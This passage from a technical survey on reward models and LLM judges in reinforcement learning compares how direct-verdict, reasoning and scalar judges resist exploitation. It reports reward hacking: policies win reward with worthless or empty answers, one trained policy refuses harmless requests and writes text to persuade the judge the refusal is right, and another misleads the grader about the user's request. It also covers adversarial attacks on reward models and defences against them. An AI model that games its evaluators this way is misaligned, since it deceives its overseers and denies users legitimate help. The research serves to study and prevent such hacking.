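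A direct-verdict judge did much better in the same role. When the hybrid used the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the training reward was within 0.004 of the oracle's at every reported checkpoint up to iteration 550. The policy reached 21.7 percent on the AIME 2024 contest, compared with 20.4 percent for the best of the other runs on the same training problems. The paper reports only one such run and gives no other benchmark results for it.

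Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers without training a policy. They paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answers, such as symbols, random text and bare claims to be correct. The table shows how often each verifier accepted them, averaged over the 13 kinds.

| Verifier | Form | Worthless answers accepted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | Direct verdict | 0.1 |
| xVerify 3B | Direct verdict | 0.4 |
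| DeepSeek reasoning model 1.5B | Reasoning | 12.3 |
| The same model after verifier training | Reasoning | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier 1.5B | Reasoning | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reasoning | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Reasoning | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Reasoning | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Reasoning | 12.0 |

The paper offers two explanations for the difference. First, a reasoning verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text toward the wrong conclusion, whereas a direct-verdict judge writes no such text. Second, training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers may teach it to ignore irrelevant features, while a model that learns to write whole judgements can pick up misleading associations with style.

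The case of the misread symbol fits the idea of steered reasoning, but the experiments don't test either explanation separately. Another group trained the xVerify models on its own data, so their robustness may come from what they learned rather than how they answer. The DeepSeek model's prompt also changed after fine-tuning. The new prompt added the question and dropped an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, which may account for part of the rise from 12.3 to 18.8 percent.

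Reasoning verifiers can also work well in training. On the second mathematics dataset, a policy trained with General-Verifier averaged 60.6, compared with 58.7 for one trained with the program alone and 55.5 for one trained with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model.

### Open-ended responses

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of judge on general requests without reference answers. The team used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models to predict its scores, either directly or after reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The team also scored the policies with gpt-oss-120b to see whether a rising reward meant better responses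 by the standard the judge had learned.

Every policy trained on a direct-verdict judge ended in reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their judges, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy, tried at four strengths with the largest judge, didn't prevent it either.

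By contrast, when the policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The strongest policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also did well on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 89.6 on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

But in all 100 of the Llama policy's responses that Liu and colleagues inspected, the policy declined a harmless request and added text designed to convince a judge that declining was right. The judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to responses crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings about this particular trick didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from being fooled. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses similarly scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts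 by misleading GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for.

The policy also exploited the reasoning judges. It found responses that fooled the judge used in training, gpt-oss-120b (the standard), and a third model from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. With direct-verdict judges, gpt-oss-120b could at least detect that something had gone wrong. The inspected responses came from late in training, so some of the slower improvement earlier may have been genuine.

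### Imitation, reasoning length and rubrics

Liu and colleagues varied how they built the judges to find out why the reasoning judges did so well by the standard's scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and what happened to policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
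|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Direct verdict with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better for some policies, lower on average |
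| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then improved further through reinforcement learning. Skipping distillation lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than a point, but the policies trained on it failed under the standard, as if they had been trained on a direct-verdict judge. A judge that imitates another model's reasoning probably picks up that model's blind spots along with its criteria. If so, an exploit that works on the judge is likely to work on the model it imitated, which would explain both the high scores and the deception behind them.

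Longer reasoning also helped by this measure. The 8B judge in the main experiment wrote about 980 tokens per judgement, and versions that wrote less led to worse policies. The 14B direct-verdict judge received rubrics, which were lists of criteria the standard model wrote for each request, during both its own training and the policy's. With these rubrics, it agreed with the standard model slightly more than any of the reasoning judges did, but policies trained on it still ended in reward hacking.

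### Why the two studies differ

Huang's "discriminative" xVerify and Liu's "non-reasoning" judges are both direct-verdict judges. Judges of this type resisted exploitation in one study and were exploited in the other, so their form alone can't explain either result.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A verifier with a reference answer only has to reject whatever doesn't match, while a judge of open-ended responses has to assess quality, which gives a policy many more ways to exploit it. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at ByteDance. The team's pairwise judge, which directly predicts how a response compares with a reference, resisted exploitation better when the reference was a known correct answer than when it was the best of several samples from the starting policy.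 Programs that check answers resisted it best. Across a large set of new prompts, the judge rated about 90 percent of the policy's responses above the reference. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference, and that the highest-scoring ones tended to show the worst exploitation. This comparison also involves different kinds of tasks, so it doesn't isolate the value of a correct reference.

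The two studies also measured success differently. In the mathematics experiments, GPT-4o acted as the oracle and had the correct answer, so it was unlikely to accept a random string. The standard in the open-ended experiments was not tied to a correct answer. A person reading those responses would probably have concluded that both kinds of judge had failed.

Training data matters too. Liu and colleagues trained both forms from the same family of models on scores from the same standard, so their comparison is more direct than one between verifiers from different groups. But the reasoning judges also learned from the standard's written reasoning, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

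The effect of the judge's size is harder to interpret. In Huang's tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and other large general models were hard to fool, but the 72B mathematics version of Qwen2.5 was not. However, when Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the general 72B Qwen2.5 as a verifier in reinforcement learning for *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, training collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the sort of phrase that might open a solution. In a separate test on questions from many subjects, the general 72B model accepted ten such empty responses 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 9 percent for the 7B model from the same series.

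Differences in the prompt may explain much of this conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made the judge substantially harder to fool. Huang's prompt for general models omitted the question and included a warning against nonsensical answers. Zhao's judges could be fooled even when they returned only YES or NO, and asking for reasoning first did not reliably help.

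### Scalar models under attack

Neither Huang nor Liu tested a scalar model. Huang's two explanations both suggest that such a model would be hard to fool, because it writes no reasoning that a response could steer and learns only to separate better responses from worse ones.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, show that scalar models have serious weaknesses too. They trained a policy for the sole purpose of finding responses that a reward model overrates. Its reward was

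$$r_{\text{attack}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. This formula applied only if $R_1$ was above the average for the starting policy's responses, and any other response got a lower reward. The attack policy therefore looked for responses that one model liked and the other strongly disliked, since those are likely to be bad responses that the first model has misjudged.

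The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading discriminative reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored it higher than an ordinary response but human or language-model judges preferred the ordinary one. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Ordinary training is a much less efficient way to find such weaknesses. In a controlled test with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was best for its quality. Of its responses, 7.6 percent counted as successful attacks, compared with 100 percent for the policy trained to attack.

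Small edits can also fool a scalar model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took responses that people had rejected and repeatedly changed characters or words, keeping the changes that raised the score. With a 3-billion-parameter scalar model, the rejected response ended up scoring higher than the preferred one in 93 percent of cases, after about 98 edits on average. More natural word substitutions succeeded in 99 percent of cases.

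These rates can't be compared with xVerify's 0.4 percent, because Huang and colleagues used a fixed list of worthless answers, while the attacks on scalar models involved searching for each model's weaknesses. The tasks also differed, since the scalar models judged open-ended responses without a reference answer. The results do show that a model isn't protected from exploitation just because it judges without writing anything.

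*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (2026)* attributes the weakness of scalar models to accidental correlations. The scalar head combines thousands of features of the text, and any feature that accompanied preferred responses in the training data can raise the score, even if it is unrelated to quality.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

The fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier was more accurate than the original and easier to exploit. In Liu's experiments, the 14B direct-verdict judge agreed with the standard more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained on the direct-verdict judge lost quality by that standard. A test set consists mostly of ordinary responses, so a judge can score well and still have a serious weakness that the set doesn't reveal.

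Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this directly with seven judges, six of which Huang and colleagues had also studied. They propose that a policy exploits a weakness only if it sometimes produces the response in question and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces a particular kind of worthless answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts that kind with probability $f$, then the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

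$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Suppose the policy samples 256 responses per training step. A worthless type of answer that makes up 4 percent of responses, and that the judge accepts half the time, earns about 5.1 rewards per step. Another worthless type that makes up 0.3 percent, and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, earns about 0.7. The policy should learn to exploit the more common type first, even though the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

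On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy produced worthless answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on data that contained 14 kinds of worthless answers at different rates, then trained it with each of the seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

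Lyu and colleagues measured how well each quantity separated exploited kinds from unexploited ones across 24 runs with four of the judges. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Exposure scored 0.974 and the judge's acceptance rate 0.937. Test accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing, because the policy tended to exploit the more accurate judges. Four judges are too few to establish that accuracy generally makes exploitation more likely, but accuracy was clearly no use for predicting it.

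The fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier was more accurate than the original (0.979 versus 0.933), but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The policy never exploited the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify, which accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems. These results agree with Huang's about which verifiers are safer in training, though they come from one small policy, problems with integer answers, and exploits the researchers planted.

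Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy rarely solved. GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when rewards are rarer. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

Shen and colleagues reduced reward hacking by choosing prompts they describe as harder. This seems to conflict with Lyu's result, but the two use "hard" in different senses, and a prompt can be hard in one sense and not the other. Shen and colleagues chose prompts on which their judge gave the policy's responses low scores, so the policy was not yet fooling the judge on them. Lyu's hard problems were ones that the policy usually answered incorrectly.

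### Hardening a judge

The usual way to make a reward model harder to exploit is to train it on examples of exploitation. Zhao and colleagues took the 160,000 examples used to train Su and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier and added 20,000 responses cut off after their first sentence and labelled as incorrect. Su's verifier was already much more robust than most general models. After the extra training, it accepted none of the ten empty responses on questions from many subjects. On open-domain questions, the acceptance rate for one symbol fell from 11.0 to 2.9 percent. Agreement with human judgements remained high (Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so the model hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

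The same approach works for scalar models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, and the final policies were better.

Tamber and colleagues instead changed the loss. If $y'$ is a corrupted copy of response $y$, the reward model pays a penalty whenever the copy scores higher:

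$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = w\,\max\!\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The corrupted copies contained typing errors, substituted words or unrelated sentences. Combining this penalty with training on small disturbances to the network's internal representation of the text reduced the success rate of simple edits against the 3B model from 93 to 63 percent, but natural word substitutions still succeeded in 97 percent of cases. Training against one kind of attack often did little against another. For example, models trained to withstand changed words often remained vulnerable to inserted sentences.

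Accuracy on two preference benchmarks barely changed, falling from 63.3 to 62.9 percent, but hardened 8B reward models produced better policies. With the stronger of two penalties for drift, the policy from a moderately hardened model won 46 percent of comparisons against the unhardened model's policy and lost 40 percent, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. With the weaker penalty, it won 46 percent and lost 43 percent. The policy from a more strongly hardened model also beat the unhardened model's, even though that reward model had a higher loss on ordinary preference data. The hardened models' policies drifted less from the starting model, which is consistent with less exploitation. However, Liu's results are a reason for caution about any gain measured only by a language model.

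Some defences don't need examples of attacks. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary (2025)* describes a network that learns from preference pairs and also learns to predict separate scores for several qualities of a response. Learning both made its overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data.

Blocking a known exploit with a rule achieves less. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first worthless answer the policy had exploited. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking (2026)* similarly argues that most existing defences either require developers to know the weakness in advance or repair the reward model once and don't watch for new exploits as training continues.

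A developer can watch for exploits by regularly scoring some of the policy's responses with a separate judge, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This works only if the judge doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses. In Liu's experiments, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also been the reward model's teacher and shared its weaknesses, and people discovered what the policy was doing only by reading its responses.

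## Dense rewards from written judgements

So far, generative models have mostly judged whole responses, and dense rewards have mostly come from discriminative models. A developer may want both criteria written in ordinary language and separate credit for each part of a response. The most direct way to get both is to have a judge write a verdict on every step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains such judges either to output only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step or to write a rationale before each verdict. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) points out that the scores of such judges depend heavily on how well the judges can reason.

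### Judges that reason about each step

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a judge that checks all the steps of a mathematics solution in one long piece of reasoning. They started from open reasoning models, which without further training often got stuck in loops, ran out of tokens, or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. To create training examples, they had the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ check solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human marks on steps. They kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human mark, covering about 8,000 steps. Fine-tuning the largest judge on these checks took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

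When the team kept checks based only on whether the final verdict was right, instead of requiring every step to match, it got nearly twice as many examples (128,000 instead of 65,000) but a substantially worse judge.

The main baseline was a discriminative model trained from the same base on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM was better at finding errors. Search guided by the scores of its 1.5-billion-parameter version solved about 5 percentage points more MATH problems than search guided by the baseline. The 14B version led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on coding, although it had trained only on mathematics. The physics test had just 86 questions, so the lead there was about seven questions. ThinkPRM also learned from QwQ's written reasoning, not just from the 8,000 labels. Still, the experiment shows that a model that can already reason needs few human labels to judge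 steps well.

GenPRM, another reasoning judge for steps, also learned from a fixed set of filtered examples. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training soon stops helping, and use reinforcement learning instead. They first taught the policy to divide its own solutions into chunks with one purpose each, which reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without affecting accuracy. They then sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success before and after each chunk. In one version, a chunk is labelled good if the chance after it is more than a set fraction of the chance before it. With a fraction of 0.8, a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 is acceptable, but a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 is not. The judge reasons about one chunk at a time and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label.

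The table shows scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. The score combines accuracy on solutions with right final answers and accuracy on solutions with wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

| Judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| No reasoning, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
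| Reasoning, supervised training on filtered examples | 23.1 | – |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the larger model, reinforcement learning and reasoning each contributed about half of the improvement over the discriminative baseline. For the smaller one, reasoning added only two points. The mix of labels mattered as much as either reinforcement learning or reasoning. When 56.5 percent of the training chunks were good, instead of exactly half, the 7B reasoning judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

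The reasoning judge beat the discriminative judge by 25 points at finding errors on ProcessBench, but by only 2 points when the judges were used to help a policy solve problems. Xiong and colleagues let the policy write one chunk at a time and rewrite any chunk that the judge rejected, up to five times. Averaged over two sets of problems, the 7B policy solved 57.4 percent alone, 61.3 percent with the discriminative judge and 63.3 percent with the reasoning judge.

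Written reasoning is not essential for a high ProcessBench score either. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) lists a score of 78.3 for a discriminative 72B Qwen model trained on step labels. StepWiser, with a tenth as many parameters, had a best single-judgement score of 61.9. The discriminative model may generalize less well, since Khalifa and colleagues found that a 7B model from the same series did poorly on code.

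Khalifa and colleagues tested their judge in selection and search, and Xiong and colleagues also used theirs to choose solutions for fine-tuning. Neither group used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit them. ThinkPRM also has two weaknesses that would matter if it were a source of rewards. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, like the verdict probabilities of other reasoning judges, and it is more likely to mark a step as wrong after marking an earlier one wrong.

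### A finer score for the whole response

Essays and advice rarely have steps that are right or wrong, but a rubric can divide the judgement of a response into criteria. Some researchers call the resulting reward dense because it can take many values, although it is still a single number for the whole response.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions for a document search system. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric. A frozen language model then scores each rewrite from 0 to 2 on four criteria: keeping the meaning (weight 0.35), naming the key entities (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A rewrite that gets a 1 on either entities or specificity and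 full marks on everything else has a rubric score of 0.875, so the score doesn't show which criterion the rewrite fell short on or which words were at fault.

A finer score still helps GRPO by making ties within a group rarer. The full reward combines the rubric score with a program's measure of how well the search worked. With this reward, scores differed within 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent for a reward that recorded only whether the search succeeded.

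But breaking ties did not improve the search by itself. Without the rubric, the program's graded measure still gave differing rewards within 41 percent of groups, but the trained model found an answer in the top three documents for 71.9 percent of questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0 percent. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is relative to the success-or-failure reward, which made the search worse than no rewriting. The test questions also had known answers, which the program used, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that lack them.

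### Spreading a verdict over tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, work out which tokens influenced a judge's verdict on each criterion of a rubric. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy that reads the response $y$ and a criterion $c$, then outputs only "True" or "False". Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, the list of numbers that represents the token in the judge's input. If the verdict is "True", the system computes

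$$g_t = \nabla_{e_t} \log p(\text{True} \mid x, y, c), \qquad w_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{g_t^\top e_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad r_t = w_t\, r$$

The gradient $g_t$ measures how the verdict's log-probability responds to small changes in the token's embedding. Its product with $e_t$ estimates how much that log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. The softmax turns these estimates into positive weights that add up to 1, which divide the criterion's reward $r$ among the tokens. The estimate is rough because it assumes the log-probability changes linearly as the embedding goes to zero. The gradient also shrinks as the verdict's probability approaches 1, so the weights tend to be most even for the most probable verdicts.

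The training algorithm then credits each token with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, and normalizes these sums over every token in the group. Suppose a group has two responses of four tokens each, and only the first meets the criterion. The weights of the first response's tokens are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response: reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
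| First response: reward from here on | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| First response: advantage | +1.80 | +1.55 | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| Second response: advantage | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

The second token influenced the verdict most, but the first gets more credit because the rest of the response followed from it. The last token gets a penalty even though the response succeeded. In the failed response, all tokens get the same penalty, because the method computes gradients only for "True" verdicts. The method can locate a fault only if the rubric lists that fault as a criterion with a negative weight.

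Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two medical and two scientific datasets of open-ended questions. A larger Qwen3 model graded the responses, and the table shows the average score across the four datasets. RuscaRL also rewards whole responses but uses the rubrics to guide the policy's exploration.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
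| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

Grad2Reward scored 2 to 3.5 points higher than GRPO, and the results were similar with another grader. Using a 30-billion-parameter judge for the smallest policy added less than a point.

The gain depended on how the method divided the reward among tokens. Two variants that weighted tokens by the size of the gradient and ignored its direction averaged 41.3 and 41.9, about the same as GRPO's 41.7. Zhang and colleagues report that both improved on GRPO, but their table for this test lists the untrained model's scores in the GRPO row.

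Hu and colleagues ran stronger checks of this kind. Their method weights tokens by gradients from a scalar reward model. Two rival methods, P2T and RED, also use a reward model to assign credit to tokens. The table shows win rates for a Qwen3 14B policy that began with light fine-tuning.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T: estimated effect of replacing each token | 36.4 | 29.7 |
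| RED: change in the score after each token | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| Hu's method | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| Same weights, shuffled among tokens | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| Direction ignored | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Shuffling the weights kept them as uneven as before but put them on the wrong tokens, and the policy did worse than with plain GRPO. Ignoring direction ruined the policy. Poor credit assignment can therefore be much worse than none. The gains also varied by starting model. For the official instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, the improvements on all three chat benchmarks were smaller than the variation between runs.

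P2T is the closest of these methods to Grad2Reward because both use gradients with respect to the input, but P2T did no better than GRPO here. The tasks and reward sources differ, so this does not refute Zhang's results, but it is a reason to replicate them. Benchmarks like ProcessBench are possible because people can mark the wrong step in a mathematics solution, but no one has an equivalent list of the words that made a piece of medical advice good. The only evidence that credit is assigned correctly there is that the policy improves.

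Grad2Reward uses criteria written in plain language, but its judge gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. If the judge did reason first, the verdict would depend mostly on the judge's own text, and the gradient with respect to the response would probably be less informative about how the response affected the verdict.

### Predicting the reward to come

PPO's critic already assigns credit within a response. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the usual discriminative critic does this poorly because it has only one forward pass. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can compute in a single pass. Writing out intermediate results removes this limitation. However, these problems are worst cases. The full theoretical result also requires more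 reasoning as problems grow, while Shan and colleagues' critic can write at most 1,024 tokens.

Their method, GenAC, splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. Before each segment after the first, the critic reads the text so far, reasons about it, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the system divides by 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and its recent average reward. Training rewards a prediction $\hat v$ according to the final result $R$, which is 1 or 0:

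$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2$$

If the critic predicts a 0.6 chance of success, its reward is 0.84 when the attempt succeeds and 0.64 when it fails. Its average reward is highest when the prediction equals the true chance of success, so the reward favors accurate predictions over optimistic ones.

In a test with a fixed policy, discriminative critics had similar errors at all sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though their errors varied widely between runs. Generative critics were more accurate at every size and improved with size. The generative critic picked the most promising of eight possible next segments 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the discriminative critic and 12.5 percent for guessing. Even with hints about the policy, GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129 compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic. A strong model can judge whether a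 solution is correct so far without being able to predict how often a particular weaker model will finish it.

GenAC uses the critic's estimates as baselines, not as rewards. With the settings in the paper, the advantage of a segment, before normalization, is the final result minus the estimate made before that segment. In one failed attempt, the critic's estimate was 0.6 after a correct beginning and 0.1 after the policy had wrongly dismissed a valid solution. The faulty segment therefore gets −0.6 and the next one −0.1. Good segments in a failed attempt still get a penalty, but the policy can't exploit the critic's errors, because the estimates never count as reward. The final reward must come from another source, which in these experiments was an answer check.

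Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 200 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 51.9 in a single run with the generative critic (GenAC), 50.9 over three runs with a discriminative critic, and 50.0 over three runs with GRPO. GenAC's lead over the discriminative critic came entirely from two contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and the two methods were about even on the other four benchmarks.

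Nikulkov takes the opposite approach and makes a scalar reward model behave like a critic, without any writing. An ordinary reward model learns only from its score at the last token, so its earlier scores mean little. When an 8B Qwen model compared only the first halves of two responses, it picked the better response 52 percent of the time. Temporally coherent reward modelling adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score, the loss for each response gains

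$$a \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 + b \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_{k+1})^2$$

The first term pulls each early score toward the final score, and the second pulls it toward the next score. Training holds the later score fixed in both terms, so early scores don't distort the final judgement. If responses with the same beginning receive final scores of 2 and 0 equally often, the early score with the smallest squared error is 1. Early scores therefore approach the expected final reward.

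With this loss, the 8B model's accuracy rose to 74 percent on first halves and stayed at 90 percent on complete responses. On a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. A version trained on mathematics with outcome labels alone scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly better than an implicit reward model (43.2) but far below models trained with step labels. Because the early scores predict the model's own final score, any bias in that score spreads to every token.

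In PPO, one such model can serve as both reward model and critic. Sharing the model cut peak memory by 27 percent and time per step by 19 percent, but did not improve the policy. In a comparison judged by a language model, a policy trained with a small adapter on the shared model won 33.7 percent of the time, and one trained with the usual pair of models won 34.3 percent.

### What the combination costs

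Flexible criteria and dense credit can be combined, but the methods that keep written reasoning need far more compute. Shan and colleagues count 2 operations per parameter for each token that a model reads or writes, and 10 for each token that GRPO writes and trains on. A mathematics solution of 770 tokens, about the average for StepWiser's policy, therefore takes 7,700 operations per parameter. If the reward model is as large as the policy, one discriminative pass adds 1,540, or 20 percent. ThinkPRM's checks run from about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Reading the solution and writing a 3,000-token check adds about 7,500 operations per parameter, which nearly doubles the total.

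StepWiser needs a judgement for each chunk, which comes to about seven per solution. Checking long reasoning would take much more compute, because solutions from reasoning models often contain more than 150 steps when divided at blank lines. Xiong and colleagues left such models out for lack of resources. Labeling chunks for their 7B judge had already taken 14 days on eight GPUs, and training the judge took another five days.

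By Shan's count, a full run with the generative critic takes 2.1 times as much compute as one with the discriminative critic and 4.5 times as much as GRPO. Judging fewer segments would reduce this, but the paper only calculates the savings and doesn't test how judging fewer segments affects the policy. It compares the methods at equal training steps. In Singh's experiments with sampled continuations, a small lead at equal steps became a large deficit at equal tokens. That may not happen here, because Shan and colleagues report that the other methods had leveled off while GenAC was still improving. But GRPO could have used the extra compute for larger groups or harder prompts, and a lead of about two points from a single run is too small to show that the critic was a better use of it.

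Zhang and colleagues also measured speed in steps, and Grad2Reward reached GRPO's scores in a little over half as many steps as GRPO. The extra compute is probably modest because their judge writes only one token per criterion, though each satisfied criterion needs its own backward pass. Hu and colleagues come closest to comparing methods at equal compute, because their method used only 5.7 to 9.1 percent more GPU time than GRPO with the same number of rollouts. However, their reward model is scalar, so the best-controlled gain from dense credit on open-ended tasks did not come from a written judgement.
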